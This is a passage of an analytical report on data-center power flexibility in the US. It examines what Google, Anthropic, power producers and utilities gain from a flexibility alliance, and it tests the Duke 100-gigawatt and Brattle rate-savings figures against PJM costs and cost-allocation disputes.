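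This is a reasonable answer to the charge that the rules would shut out competitors, but the founders still have a commercial interest in them. Nvidia can sell chips to a site whether it qualifies with batteries or with Conductor, and Emerald AI can sell software to coordinate the batteries. Both companies gain from almost any rule that gives flexible data centers a faster connection.

A neutrally worded rule can also favor one technology once regulators set the thresholds. Requiring a response within one second would suit batteries and exclude Conductor, judging by its results in London, while requiring a ten-hour cut would suit software and exclude most batteries. In its slides, Emerald AI asks for technology-neutral standards partly because they keep "software-enabled solutions in scope". Regulators should base the thresholds on what the local grid needs and be wary of any that match what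 a supplier has already demonstrated.

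## What do Google and Anthropic, which run AI models, bring and gain?

Google and Anthropic develop AI models, so they are among the few members that would have to slow their own computing when the grid is short of power. Google is also the only hyperscaler in the group. It brings signed contracts with utilities, and it employs the lead author of the study behind the alliance's best-known figure, the 100 gigawatts that flexibility could free up. Anthropic brings high demand for power and a public promise about who will pay for it.

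### Google's gigawatt

In March 2026, Google announced that its long-term energy contracts included 1 gigawatt of demand response. *A new milestone for smart, affordable electricity growth* (Terrell, 2026) names five utilities: Indiana Michigan Power, the Tennessee Valley Authority, Entergy Arkansas, Minnesota Power and DTE Energy, which serves the Detroit area. The first two signed in 2025. Terrell does not break down the gigawatt by utility.

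When a utility asks Google to cut a data center's power use, the company limits some of the machine learning work there or shifts it elsewhere. According to Latitude Media's *In Michigan, Google is funding 2 GW of clean power*, Google began in 2023 with non-urgent jobs, such as processing YouTube videos. It extended the method to machine learning in 2025, after a demonstration with the public utility in Omaha. Google has also used it outside trials, during periods of grid stress in Oregon, Nebraska, the Southeast, Europe and Taiwan. That gives it more operating experience than most alliance members have, though the size of those cuts isn't public.

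The gigawatt that Google's Tyler Norris described as "committed" at the alliance's launch is the most that utilities can ask Google to cut, and it doesn't measure how much Google has ever cut at once. World Energy, a news site, reports a commitment of "up to" 1 gigawatt. Not all of that capacity was in service at the launch, although Sivaram said that Google "runs" a portfolio of roughly a gigawatt. The largest piece with a known size is 350 megawatts at a Michigan campus that Google hasn't built yet, under a contract that state regulators had not approved when the alliance launched.

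How often Google must respond is mostly unknown, as Terrell writes only of "certain hours or times of the year". Older programs for factories give a rough idea of what is normal. For example, two large Californian utilities may interrupt enrolled customers for at most 180 hours a year, or ten times a month.

Google's commitments total a gigawatt, which is a lot for one company but only about 2.4 percent of the 41 gigawatts that Goldman Sachs analysts expect US data centers to draw in 2026. The analysts expect that draw to reach 66 gigawatts in 2027. Terrell writes that there are limits to how flexible a data center can be, and that only certain locations will have the capability.

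### The contract in Indiana

The Indiana case shows most clearly what such a contract contains. The Indiana Utility Regulatory Commission's *Order of the Commission* (2026) approved Google's contract with Indiana Michigan Power on April 29, nine months after the utility filed it. The contract covers a data center in Fort Wayne that has had power since November 2024. It took effect only on approval, so it was not in force when Google announced its gigawatt in March.

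Under one part of the contract, Google supplies the utility with capacity from clean power plants, which counts toward the reserves PJM requires. The other part covers two demand-response programs. The first lets the utility call on Google to cut its power use, at the utility's discretion, to lower the utility's peak, subject to limits on notice and the number of interruptions. The second applies in PJM emergencies. Google earns credits for taking part and pays a penalty if it fails to respond. It may not enroll in anyone else's demand-response program at the same time.

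The utility's other customers in Indiana fund the credits through a charge on their bills. The utility argues that Google's cuts benefit everyone by lowering its capacity and transmission costs. The other customers benefit if the savings exceed the credits, but the utility acknowledged that it had not calculated the savings from the peak-cutting program.

Dan Mellinger, an engineer who testified for the consumer group Citizens Action Coalition, supported the contract with conditions. He called it a commendable precedent and thought it more robust than the utility's existing programs. But he testified that the required cut is only a small percentage of the site's total load, so the data center would add a good deal to the utility's peak even while complying. He considered the penalty modest compared with what the utility might have to pay in the market if Google didn't reduce its load, but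 the commission found it adequate.

Nobody outside the case can judge who was right, because the utility kept the important numbers confidential. The public version leaves out the size of the data center's load, the length of the contract, how the credits are calculated and the details of the cuts. The commission and the consumer advocates saw the full text. Google supported the confidentiality with an affidavit from one of its vice presidents. The commissioners wrote that they "struggle to accept" the utility's case for confidentiality, and they opened a separate proceeding to decide the issue.

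The contract is not public, which is awkward for a founder of an alliance that wants standard performance metrics. Mellinger argued that the contract could be a model for other large customers if it were public. He also asked the commission to require wider use of demand response among new large customers. The utility objected that future customers might be unable to meet such terms, and the commission said the request was outside the scope of the case.

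### The campus in Michigan

Google's planned campus in Van Buren Township, near Detroit, would draw 1 gigawatt, and a Google spokesperson told Latitude Media that 350 megawatts of this would be available for demand response. That 35 percent cut would be much deeper than the "small percentage" in Fort Wayne. It would also be deeper than the 25 percent cut in Emerald AI's Phoenix trial, and the campus would be thousands of times larger than that trial.

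Michigan's regulators approved DTE's contracts for Google's data center on October 1, according to *Michigan regulators OK DTE contracts for Google data center* (Allnutt, 2026). Two weeks later the township approved the site plan, which *Township vote paves way for Michigan's second hyperscale data center* (House, 2026) describes as the last major permit before construction. The campus should start operating by late 2027. In November, Michigan's attorney general, Dana Nessel, asked the regulators to rehear the case (*Nessel challenges MPSC approval of DTE's Google data center contracts*, The Alpena News, 2026).

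Flexibility does little to solve Nessel's main concern. DTE will build solar plants and batteries for the campus, and Google's contracts run for 20 years. If Google used less power than expected or closed the site early, other customers might have to pay for equipment that nobody needed. The contracts require Google to pay each month for at least 80 percent of the demand it has reserved, but Nessel wanted 90 percent. Planet Detroit quotes DTE as saying it would not seek to recover such losses from other customers.

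The case also casts doubt on the idea that flexible data centers can run on the existing grid alone, because DTE clearly expects Google's campus to need new supply. Along with the 350 megawatts of demand response, the plan includes up to 1,600 megawatts of renewable power and 480 megawatts of storage. Shannon Fisk, a lawyer for the Sierra Club in the case, expects the campus to need about 200 megawatts of capacity beyond that. DTE also wants to build two gas plants with a combined 2,100 megawatts, though not all of that can be attributed to Google, because the utility is replacing a coal plant as well.

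### What Google gains

The main benefit, which Terrell acknowledges, is that demand response lets new data centers "connect more rapidly to local grids". It can fill the gap until slower projects such as power plants and storage are ready.

Google already gets this benefit through its own contracts, so it could have stayed out of the alliance. But it has no routine way to get those contracts. The Indiana contract took nine months to approve, and the Michigan one is still in dispute. If regulators adopted common rules for flexible customers, Google could presumably skip much of this bargaining. Strict verification rules might even suit Google, since it has years more practice than some competitors.

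Google also has an advantage in delivering the cuts because it owns many of its data centers and runs its own work in them. It both answers to the utility and decides whether a training job can wait. It doesn't make that decision for computing it rents to cloud customers.

### Where the 100 gigawatts come from

Sivaram's estimate of 100 gigawatts is rounded up from the 98 gigawatts in *Rethinking Load Growth*, a study by Norris, Profeta and colleagues that Duke University's Nicholas Institute published in February 2025.

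DISTRIBUTECH's conference biography, *Tyler Norris*, lists the study's lead author as head of market innovation on Google's advanced energy team. The Nicholas Institute's *Climate Pathfinder* (2025) reported his new position in November 2025, nine months after the study came out, so he did not write it as a Google employee. The study does mention Google, Emerald AI and Verrus, which all later joined the alliance, as examples of companies working on flexibility. His present employer matters less than the fact that the data are public and the method is simple enough for others to repeat.

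The study covers 22 balancing authorities, which match electricity supply and demand in their areas and together serve about 95 percent of US peak demand. For each one, Norris and colleagues found the highest summer and winter peaks in hourly demand from 2016 through 2024 and treated them as the most the system could serve in each season. They then added a constant new load to every hour and calculated how much of it would have to go unserved to keep total demand below the seasonal peak. Finally, they found the size of new load at which the unserved electricity per year, averaged over the nine years, equaled a chosen share of what that load could use in a year.

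In the made-up region from the start of this report, for example, the highest demand was 9,800 megawatts, so that becomes the limit. A new 500-megawatt data center can run at full power whenever everyone else draws 9,300 megawatts or less. When they draw 9,550, it has to cut its draw by half. When they reach 9,800, it has to stop drawing from the grid.

Norris and colleagues repeated the calculation for four levels of curtailment.

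| Share of the new load's yearly electricity cut | New load that fits | Hours a year with any cut | Hours with a cut of more than half | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 12 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 22 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 43 | 2.5 hours |
| 5% | 215 GW | 1,848 | 204 | 4.5 hours |

The percentages in the first column refer to energy, not time. A cut of 0.5 percent equals about 44 hours at full power, but the data centers would spread it over 177 hours, because most cuts are partial. Their power use would therefore fall by about 25 percent on average during those hours (44 divided by 177). This is evidently the source of the popular figure that Emerald AI and NVIDIA cite, a 25 percent cut for up to 200 hours a year.

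That version turns an average into a requirement. In the 98-gigawatt case, the cut must exceed 25 percent in 71 of the 177 hours, and 50 percent in 22 of those. In the hour of the record itself, the method leaves no room for the new load. A data center that could cut its power use by at most 25 percent would fall short in the hours for which utilities build. The deepest documented cut in Emerald AI's trials was 40 percent, so software alone could not deliver the 98 gigawatts as Norris and colleagues calculated them. Batteries, generators or moving the work to another region would have to cover the rest. The study allows for this by counting on-site generation and shifted work as flexibility.

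The Duke figure of 98 gigawatts is the full power demand of the data centers that could connect, while Google's 1 gigawatt is the amount by which its data centers can cut their demand. Google's figure therefore shouldn't be counted as a hundredth of Duke's.

Norris and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate leaves out the transmission network, which is its largest gap. A region may have plenty of power overall but lack a line that can carry another 500 megawatts to a particular suburb. They write that the results "cannot be taken as an accurate estimate" of the load that the system could add. The study also does not account for how quickly power plants can start up and change their output. But it also excludes the reserves that grid operators hold above their record peaks. Counting some of those would allow more new load, or smaller cuts for the same load.

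The regional results are less encouraging than the national total. PJM has the most room of any area, at 18 gigawatts with 0.5 percent curtailment and 24 gigawatts with 1 percent, but it expects 30 gigawatts of data center growth between 2024 and 2030. Even if every new data center were flexible and transmission were no obstacle, PJM would need new capacity for some of them.

### Why more load is not more energy

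Claims that flexibility can "unlock" 100 gigawatts refer to room on the grid to connect customers, not to new power plants. Someone still has to generate the electricity those customers use.

In the study's 76-gigawatt case, the new load could use up to 657,000 gigawatt-hours a year, roughly a sixth of current US consumption. Curtailment would remove only 1,643 gigawatt-hours of that. Existing plants would have to produce nearly all the rest by running in hours when they are now idle. Many of these plants burn gas, so fuel use and emissions would rise, and wholesale prices probably would too. Owners also take plants offline for maintenance in the mild months, so some of the spare capacity is less available than it appears on a chart of hourly demand.

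Norris and colleagues warn that their results don't prove the country can manage without new peak capacity or a larger grid. Emerald AI's chief scientist, Ayse Coskun, similarly told TechCrunch that her company's product reduces the need for more generation but doesn't eliminate it, according to The News International.

A flexible data center is still easier to supply than an inflexible one. The case for flexibility is that it saves time and avoids the need for plants that would run for only a few dozen hours a year. But it doesn't determine where the other 99 percent of the electricity will come from.

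### The rival figures

The News International supports the 100-gigawatt figure with what looks like a second estimate. It says a Goldman Sachs study found that capping grid use at 90 percent for a few hours at a time could free up 76 gigawatts.

The original is *Bridging the Gap* (Long and Lee, 2025), an August 2025 article from the Goldman Sachs Global Institute. It takes the figure of 76 gigawatts from the Duke study, which it cites and which is in the first row of the table above, so it isn't independent support. Latitude Media had already reported the same number in *The US grid may have over 100 GW of load to spare* in February, on the day the study came out. According to its disclaimer, the Goldman Sachs article is also not a product of the bank's investment research division.

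Neither Long and Lee's article nor the Duke calculation includes the 90 percent cap. It may be a garbled version of the study's statement that 76 gigawatts equals 10 percent of the nation's peak demand.

Some commentary credits Duke with a different finding, that cutting peak demand by 1 to 2 percent would be enough, but Norris and colleagues report no such result. The best guess is that the commentary mistook the share of hours when data centers must cut demand for the size of the cut. The study's 85 and 177 hours are about 1 and 2 percent of a year.

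All of these numbers come from one study that used one method. A proper second estimate would have to model the transmission network and could well be lower.

### What Anthropic has promised

Anthropic made its main statement on electricity, a pledge to cover data center electricity costs, on February 11, 2026, seven months before the alliance launched. The White House was then discussing a similar pledge with large technology companies (Plautz, 2026, *Anthropic pledges to cover data center electricity costs*).

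In *Covering electricity price increases*, Anthropic makes four commitments. It will pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centers, through higher monthly electricity charges. It will work to bring new power generation online to match its needs, and where that generation isn't ready, it will estimate how much its demand raises other people's prices and cover the increase. It is investing in "curtailment systems" that reduce its data centers' power use at peak times. The fourth commitment concerns jobs and the environment in the towns where the data centers are located.

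The third commitment covers nearly all of the alliance's program, but it is the least specific. So far it is a statement on Anthropic's own website, and Anthropic doesn't name a site, a number of megawatts or a utility that could call for the cut. Google, by contrast, has contracts that a regulator can enforce, although they are partly secret.

The second commitment is more demanding. Anthropic explains that data centers can raise prices in two ways, by requiring new grid equipment and by adding demand to a tight market. Curtailment at the peak addresses the equipment problem well, but it eases market demand only while it is happening, and a flexible data center runs at full power for most of the year. The effect on prices across a region is difficult to estimate, and Anthropic says it will work on this with utilities and outside experts.

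### Who controls the power

Anthropic's promises apply directly only where it develops data centers with partners for its own use. In November 2025 it announced a $50 billion plan for such sites, beginning in New York and Texas. At these sites it can settle the terms before construction, so it could ask for batteries or have its partner sign a flexible contract with the utility.

But Anthropic also rents a lot of computing from cloud companies, including Amazon and Google. For capacity it leases in existing data centers, it says only that it is "exploring further ways" to address the effect on prices. This is a large exception, but an understandable one, because the building's owner normally holds the contract with the utility, while Anthropic decides what runs on the chips.

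A request to cut power then has to pass through two companies. Suppose a utility asks a cloud company to cut its power use by 50 megawatts while Anthropic is using most of the site for a training run. The cloud company benefits, through a credit from the utility or an earlier grid connection, but Anthropic loses computing time. Unless the lease gives Anthropic something in return, such as a lower price, it has good reason to refuse. *Dodging the Firm Fixation for Data Centers and the Grid* lists these "split incentives" among the field's main complications and adds that developers, operators and tenants may all be different parties.

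The alliance includes both sides of one such relationship, since Google supplies Anthropic and also invests in it. The two companies could write a lease that shares the reward for flexibility and offer it as a template for others. Neither appears to have announced one.

### Which AI work can wait

A model developer's most obvious contribution is training, the long process of building a model from large amounts of data. A training run can pause and later resume from its saved progress, as in Emerald AI's trials, without customers noticing. The developer loses some time, and its expensive chips sit idle during the pause.

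Pausing a large run can strain the grid. Thousands of chips work in step and tend to start and stop together, so a site's power draw can swing by hundreds of megawatts over a short interval. The site's operator therefore has to lower and restore the power gradually, as utilities asked in the Phoenix trial.

The other kind of work is inference, in which a finished model answers its users. Most inference can't be postponed but can run in a distant data center, and Long and Lee argue that users would hardly notice the distance. A chatbot may take 20 seconds to write a long answer, while a signal between New York and Tokyo takes about 0.17 seconds each way. They expect users to become still more patient with AI agents, which can work on a task for many minutes without supervision. Their argument is plausible for network delay, but a developer that is short of computing power may have no free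 chips in the distant data center.

Some inference can be delayed. Developers sell batch processing, in which a business submits thousands of documents and accepts the results hours later for a lower price. A developer that wanted more flexible demand could increase that discount at peak times.

How much a data center can cut its power use depends heavily on its mix of training and inference. Norris and colleagues cite EPRI estimates that training accounts for 30 to 40 percent of an AI model's yearly energy use and inference for about 60 percent. A single site with this mix would have to cut training power by between 63 and 83 percent to lower its total by 25 percent without touching inference. Developers often concentrate training at particular sites, and those could cut far more deeply than a site that mostly serves users. A utility should therefore want to know what a data center will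 be running, and whether that might change after it connects.

Skeptics quoted by Latitude Media say AI companies may become less willing to pause any computing as they earn more from chatbots and agents, because idle chips would then mean lost revenue as well as lost time.

### Why Anthropic might have joined

The launch coverage includes no statement from Anthropic about why it joined. Harder and Sivaram both name the company as a member, but neither quotes it or explains its reasons.

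Anthropic's February commitments suggest a few reasons for it to join. Anthropic wrote that training a single leading model would soon take gigawatts of power, and that the US AI sector would need at least 50 gigawatts within several years. It also said it supported federal policies to speed up grid connections, which the alliance lobbies for.

Anthropic's promise to pay for grid upgrades gives it a more direct interest in the alliance. Because it has agreed to cover 100 percent of these costs, it saves money whenever a utility decides that an upgrade isn't needed. The alliance's fourth principle, that connection charges should reflect the benefits a data center brings, would lower the same bill. Anthropic could then keep its promise to consumers for less money, provided that its data centers actually reduce their power use when the utility asks.

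## What do the power producers and the utility National Grid stand to gain?

When a flexible data center makes a power plant or power line unnecessary, a company in the power industry loses the chance to build it. Five of the launch partners are large energy companies. Constellation, NRG and RWE own power plants, National Grid mainly owns power lines, and AES owns both. Abraham Silverman, the Johns Hopkins researcher, supports flexibility but sees why such companies might not. In *How PJM Is Grappling With Data Center Power Demand*, a Kleinman Center for Energy Policy podcast recorded in February 2026, he says that switching data centers off for even 10 or 20 hours a year would make everything easier. But he says utilities and power producers would earn less, and data center operators would dislike it.

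### How a power plant earns money

The owner of a power plant sells energy by the megawatt-hour while the plant runs. In PJM and some other regions, the owner also sells capacity, a promise to be available when the grid is short of power. PJM sets capacity prices in auctions that are meant to be held three years ahead. When demand forecasts rise, the auction price rises too, and decades-old plants receive it along with new ones.

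Silverman puts PJM's total capacity bill at about $2.2 billion for 2023 and 2024, and says it then jumped to more than $14 billion in a single year. Howland (2026) reports in *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* that the last four auctions produced $63.6 billion in charges, and that PJM's independent market monitor attributes nearly half of that to data centers. Customers pay these charges, and most of the money goes to power plant owners.

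Lower peaks in electricity demand could reduce a power plant owner's income. Suppose a plant has a capacity of 1,000 megawatts and the auction price is $300 per megawatt per day. The owner receives about $110 million a year before the plant generates anything. If flexible data centers held down the peak and the price fell by a third, the owner would lose about $37 million a year. At a profit of $10 per megawatt-hour, the owner would have to sell another 3.7 million megawatt-hours a year to make up the loss, which means running an extra 420 megawatts around the clock. A gas plant that stands idle half the time could do that, but a nuclear plant couldn't because it already runs nearly all the time.

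Whether flexible data centers benefit a power producer depends on the alternative. A flexible data center is better for the producer than none, since it buys energy for most of the year and leaves peak demand about the same. An inflexible one that connected on the same day would be better still, because it would buy slightly more energy and also raise the price of capacity. But the alliance's main argument is that an inflexible data center would have to wait years to connect. A producer that accepts this argument is trading some future capacity income for energy sales now.

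High capacity prices are also less useful to the public than usual. In theory they attract new plants, but Silverman expects none before the 2030s whatever the price, partly because a company that orders a gas turbine today has to wait until 2029 or 2030 for it. Until then, the extra money mostly goes to the owners of existing plants, which is unpopular.

### Constellation and NRG

Constellation sells power from its nuclear plants to wholesale markets, businesses and homes, and it has also owned a large fleet of gas plants since buying Calpine. Its data center business is largely long contracts with technology companies. Microsoft agreed in 2024 to buy power for 20 years from a reactor at Three Mile Island that Constellation is restarting, and Meta signed a 20-year deal in 2025 for the output of the Clinton nuclear plant in Illinois.

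Contracts like these make a producer less dependent on the capacity auctions and give it a reason to want its customers connected quickly. Constellation also has a smaller business in helping customers use less electricity. The American Public Power Association reports that Constellation works with the software company GridBeyond to help business customers in PJM reduce their use at peak times. The two companies argue that this avoids building "new, expensive and unnecessary generation facilities". Constellation already owns power plants, so it has little to lose if competitors build fewer new ones.

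Constellation has supported making flexibility voluntary. In August 2025, PJM proposed that large new customers be required to cut their power use when the grid was short of supply. Constellation and two other producers, Calpine and Talen, joined Amazon, Google and Microsoft in a counterproposal. According to Latitude Media's *Hyperscalers give PJM a counterproposal on load flexibility*, data centers that volunteered would cut back for only 24 to 100 hours a year. Aniruddh Mohan of the Brattle Group thought this could be enough under many conditions if enough large customers signed up.

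The upper end of that range would cover the 85 hours of cuts in the Duke study's 76-gigawatt case, but not the 177 hours in its 98-gigawatt case. "Voluntary" can also mean two things. A data center might volunteer once, by signing a contract that requires it to respond every time, which would meet Sivaram's condition that flexibility be enforceable. Or it might decide each hot afternoon whether to respond, in which case the flexibility wouldn't be enforceable and a planner couldn't rely on it.

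NRG owns gas and other power plants, many of them in Texas, and sells electricity to millions of homes and businesses. In 2025 it began signing long-term supply contracts with data centers, and it is working with the turbine maker GE Vernova to build gas plants that could serve these customers.

NRG owns a demand-response business, CPower, which it bought from the investment firm LS Power along with about 13 gigawatts of gas plants in a deal announced in May 2025. CPower pools businesses' demand cuts, much as Voltus does, and shares the payments with its customers. When demand peaks, NRG can earn money either by running a plant or by paying a customer to use less. Low capacity prices hurt both businesses, because demand response in PJM earns the same kind of capacity payment as a plant. NRG's best outcome would be a large number of flexible data centers that need someone to manage their commitments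 and still buy their energy from NRG.

Both companies may also prefer flexibility to other proposed remedies. Tom Rutigliano of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, argued on the same podcast as Silverman that data centers should bring their own new power plants and stay out of the capacity market that serves everyone else. A data center could not then get guaranteed power by signing a contract with an old nuclear plant. The alliance's approach would let it connect early and buy power from existing plants for nearly the whole year. This motive is inferred, but it fits the companies' commercial interests.

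### RWE

RWE's American wind, solar and battery business grew sharply in 2023, when it bought the renewable energy business of Con Edison, New York City's utility. Technology companies are important customers. Microsoft, for example, has signed long-term contracts for power from RWE wind farms in Texas.

RWE's existing wind and solar plants can't produce more power when a data center opens, because their output depends on the weather. RWE gains mainly by signing contracts for new projects, and a data center developer that has no date for its grid connection is unlikely to sign one. Under a fixed-price contract, RWE is also less exposed than Constellation or NRG to a fall in peak prices.

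A flatter peak reduces profits for battery owners, however, because they charge their batteries when electricity is cheap and sell when it is expensive. A data center that pauses its computing competes directly with a battery on the same grid. RWE has some protection against this because it invested in Emerald AI. OneStop ESG also lists GE Vernova and Aramco Ventures, the venture arm of the Saudi oil company, among the energy investors in the same funding round.

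### AES, a producer with two utilities

AES builds wind, solar and battery projects and sells the power under long contracts, including a 2021 contract to supply Google's data centers in Virginia. It also owns the utilities AES Ohio, which serves the Dayton area, and AES Indiana, which serves the Indianapolis area.

The two utilities have different interests. AES Indiana is "vertically integrated", meaning it owns power plants as well as wires, and regulators let it earn a return on both. AES Ohio delivers power that others generate. If a flexible data center makes a new power plant unnecessary, AES Indiana may lose an investment, but AES Ohio loses nothing because it would not have built the plant. Both lose an investment if the data center makes a new line unnecessary.

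AES Ohio forecasts that demand will nearly triple, which suggests that losing a few investments is not its main worry. No utility can quickly build enough to meet that demand, and most of the new customers will need substations and lines even if they are flexible. Flexibility could let AES Ohio connect some of them before it finishes the largest projects. Its interest also predates the alliance, since AES joined the flexible data center project that NVIDIA announced in March 2026.

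### National Grid

National Grid delivers electricity and gas in New York and Massachusetts, but it generates no electricity itself except at some older plants on Long Island. Neither state is a major data center hub like Northern Virginia, so the company's current data center business is probably small compared with AES Ohio's.

National Grid benefits only indirectly from selling more electricity. New York and Massachusetts both use "decoupling", under which regulators set the revenue that a utility may collect. If the utility sells more than expected, it returns the surplus to customers through lower rates, so a large new customer helps the other customers first. Regulators may then find it easier to approve National Grid's new investments when bills are not already rising.

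National Grid's work with Emerald AI has been in Britain, where it owns the high-voltage transmission network in England and Wales. The two companies planned the London trial as part of a technology agreement between the US and British governments. NVIDIA says the cluster's success in meeting National Grid's targets validates the technology.

However, Emerald AI described National Grid as one of its "strategic partners and investors" when announcing the trial. As a shareholder, National Grid would gain if other utilities trusted the results. That interest doesn't cast doubt on the power measurements, and EPRI also took part, but an American regulator should not treat National Grid's endorsement as that of a disinterested utility.

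### What a utility loses when it builds less

A utility normally profits from investing in plants or wires, not from the electricity itself. Regulators let it recover the cost from customers over many years, together with a return for its shareholders. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion on new equipment, raises half of it from shareholders, and is allowed to earn 9.8 percent on that half. The shareholders receive $49 million in the first full year and gradually less as the equipment ages. If a flexible data center makes the project unnecessary, they lose that income but keep their $500 million, which they can invest elsewhere. Their true loss is therefore smaller than $49 million, but still enough to make a utility prefer building.

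*The Untapped Grid* (Hledik, Lam and Peters, 2026), the study by Brattle Group consultants that Sivaram cites, models a hypothetical utility with a peak demand of 3,000 megawatts, close to the size of AES Indiana. It adds 1,000 megawatts of new demand and compares two ways of serving it.

| | No new demand | New demand, mostly new construction | New demand, better use of the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
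| Average use of generating capacity | 43% | 44% | 53% |
| Average rate per kilowatt-hour | 14.0 cents | 14.2 cents | 13.5 cents |
| Utility's yearly earnings | $317 million | $435 million | $390 million |
| Return on shareholders' money | 9.8% | 9.8% | 10.1% |
| Time to connect the new demand | – | 5 to 10 years | 1 to 5 years |

The utility earns $45 million a year less by using its grid better than by building for everything, but it still earns $73 million a year more than it does today, and the increase comes sooner. At the midpoints of the two waiting times, 3 years and 7.5 years, using the grid better would keep the utility ahead in total earnings for about 15 years. This rough calculation ignores interest and assumes constant annual earnings, but it shows why a utility with a long line of waiting customers might accept less construction.

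The higher return in the last column depends on a rule that many utilities don't have. Hledik and colleagues assume that shareholders keep 10 percent of the net savings from customers' batteries, thermostats and similar devices. That share is worth about $10 million a year to the imaginary utility. Without such a rule, the utility would receive the ordinary return on a smaller investment.

### How a new customer can lower everyone's rates

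The argument is that a large customer spreads a utility's fixed costs over more electricity. Suppose a utility's plants and wires cost $1 billion a year regardless of how much they are used, and its customers use 10 million megawatt-hours a year. The fixed cost is then $100 per megawatt-hour. A household that uses 10 megawatt-hours a year pays $1,000 toward these fixed costs, plus the cost of fuel.

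A data center now connects and uses 1 million megawatt-hours a year. It pays $60 per megawatt-hour toward fixed costs, less than a household does, because it doesn't use the small local lines. The utility receives an extra $60 million a year.

If the data center is flexible and the new equipment it needs costs $30 million a year, $30 million is left to reduce other customers' bills, and the household saves $30 a year. If the data center is inflexible and the equipment costs $80 million, the other customers have to cover a $20 million shortfall, and the household pays $20 more. The data center uses about the same amount of electricity in both cases, so the effect on other customers' bills depends on what it pays and how much the utility has to build for it.

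Rate negotiations matter as much as engineering. If the flexible data center negotiated a discount to $25 per megawatt-hour, the household would be slightly worse off than before the data center arrived.

### The Brattle estimate

Sivaram's figure, a 3.4 percent fall in rates for each 10 percent gain in use, comes from the table above, where the average rate falls from 14.0 to 13.5 cents (the percentage is calculated from unrounded rates). A household that uses 10 megawatt-hours a year would save about $48.

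But Sivaram's wording changes the meaning. The gain in the study is 10 percentage points, from 43 to 53 percent, so the utility uses almost a quarter more of its capacity. An ordinary 10 percent gain would bring it only to about 47 percent, and the effect on rates, if proportional, would be about 1.5 percent. Hledik and colleagues also don't offer a rule for "each" gain. They modeled one main case with several variations, and they warn that the benefits shrink at high levels of use because equipment needs time to cool and owners need to take it offline for maintenance.

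Flexible data centers also account for only part of the improvement. Half of the 1,000 megawatts of new demand comes from large customers such as data centers, and the other half comes mostly from things like electric cars and heat pumps. The study assumes that 250 megawatts of the large customers' demand needs no new infrastructure because they cut back at the peak or supply their own power. It then adds 500 megawatts from measures such as batteries, controllable thermostats and efficiency improvements among smaller customers, at a cost of $50 per kilowatt a year. A data center could pay for some of these devices in other people's homes, but that is a different program from slowing down its own computing.

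In the study, ordinary construction raises everyone's rates by 1.4 percent because new capacity costs 30 percent more than old capacity, while new customers pay rates based on the utility's average past costs. Regulators could avoid much of that increase by charging large customers more, even if those customers had no flexibility in their power use. Hledik and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, and it leaves out replacing old lines and changes in gas prices.

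GridLab and the Utilize Coalition, which both promote better use of the grid, commissioned the study, and coalition members reviewed a draft. That is a reason for some caution, though the study's assumptions are unusually easy to inspect. Rates fell in all seven variations, including one where the smaller customers' devices cost twice as much. In the extreme case, where all the new demand fits without any new infrastructure, rates fell by 11 percent.

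The main result applies better to AES Indiana than to AES Ohio or National Grid. Regulators can pass a saving in generation directly to customers when a utility owns its plants, but when it buys power in a market, the price depends on the whole region. Hledik and colleagues acknowledge that capacity prices may stay high in a region like PJM, where demand is growing much faster than supply.

### What flexibility could save in PJM

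Silverman told Heatmap News at the alliance's launch that "effective flexibility" would bring consumers enormous savings. The article also cites a Johns Hopkins analysis of PJM. In its headline for the analysis, the university's energy institute said a smarter way to power data centers could save billions.

Saving billions of dollars would slow the rise in bills but not stop it, because PJM's costs are so large. Howland (2026) reports in *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs* that wholesale power cost $56.7 billion over the part of 2026 that the market monitor had counted by August. That was 46 percent, or about $18 billion, more than a year earlier. Silverman says on the podcast that flexibility would prevent the worst price spikes but that prices would still go up. He adds that the new data centers expected in PJM each year until 2030 would need around 6.5 gigawatts, about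 as much power as the Baltimore area uses on a peak day.

Two other university studies broadly support this. A Duke University report from February 2026, which the American Public Power Association summarizes, concludes that even modest cuts at peak hours could substantially reduce the number of new power plants the country needs. MIT researchers estimated that flexible data centers could lower the cost of the power system by up to 4 percent in the Mid-Atlantic, 5 percent in Texas and 2 percent in the western states, according to MIT's *How data centers can better manage energy use*.

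However, the MIT researchers assume far more flexibility than the alliance usually talks about. Data centers would have to move more than 20 percent of their consumption, and sometimes about half, out of the expensive hours. In the Duke study behind the 100-gigawatt figure, they give up only half a percent of their yearly electricity. According to the MIT paper's title, flexible data centers can also increase emissions. Rutigliano expects that many data centers told to cut their use of grid power would keep computing on diesel generators, which pollute the air nearby.

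PJM's market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, rejects the idea that flexibility can replace new supply. Bloomberg Government's *Flexible Power Use by US Data Centers is Fiction, Report Says* (2025) reports the firm's estimate that relying on flexibility could add as much as $5.48 billion a year to capacity costs. According to Energy Central, the added cost rises from about $400 million to more than $5.4 billion if 10 percent of the new AI demand fails to cut back when needed.

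This is a strong objection to loose promises. The alliance's insistence on enforceable ones only partly answers it because PJM, unlike the Texas grid operator, can't dispatch an individual data center as it would a power plant. Rutigliano explains that PJM can only order a utility to reduce its demand, and state regulators then decide whose power goes off. A contract between the data center and its utility could settle that in advance, but PJM would still need a way to confirm that the data center had cut its demand.

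### Who pays for the upgrades

Ordinary customers could lose even if flexibility lowers the total cost of the grid, because the rules for dividing that cost may assign them too much of it. FERC's June order to PJM tried to address this by calling for a standard agreement under which large customers would bear the costs and risks of the network upgrades they need (Akin Gump, *FERC Directs PJM Interconnection to Revise Tariff to Expedite Data Center Development*, 2026).

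*FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs* (Howland, 2026) reports that consumer advocates from five states objected in July that the order falls short. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel's *OPC asks federal regulators to expand and clarify ‘show cause’ order* illustrates the objection with a hypothetical data center that adds 200 megawatts to peak demand and needs $232 million of transmission investment. Customers would pay $36 million for the new equipment in the first year. Under PJM's rules, $15 million of that, or 42 percent, would fall on customers other than the data center.

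The Maryland office, which represents the state's households, thinks its example understates the problem because PJM spreads the cost of some other transmission projects across its whole region. It also disputes FERC's view that the states can protect their own residents. A state can divide costs among its utilities' customers, but it can't shift a charge to another state after PJM has assigned it.

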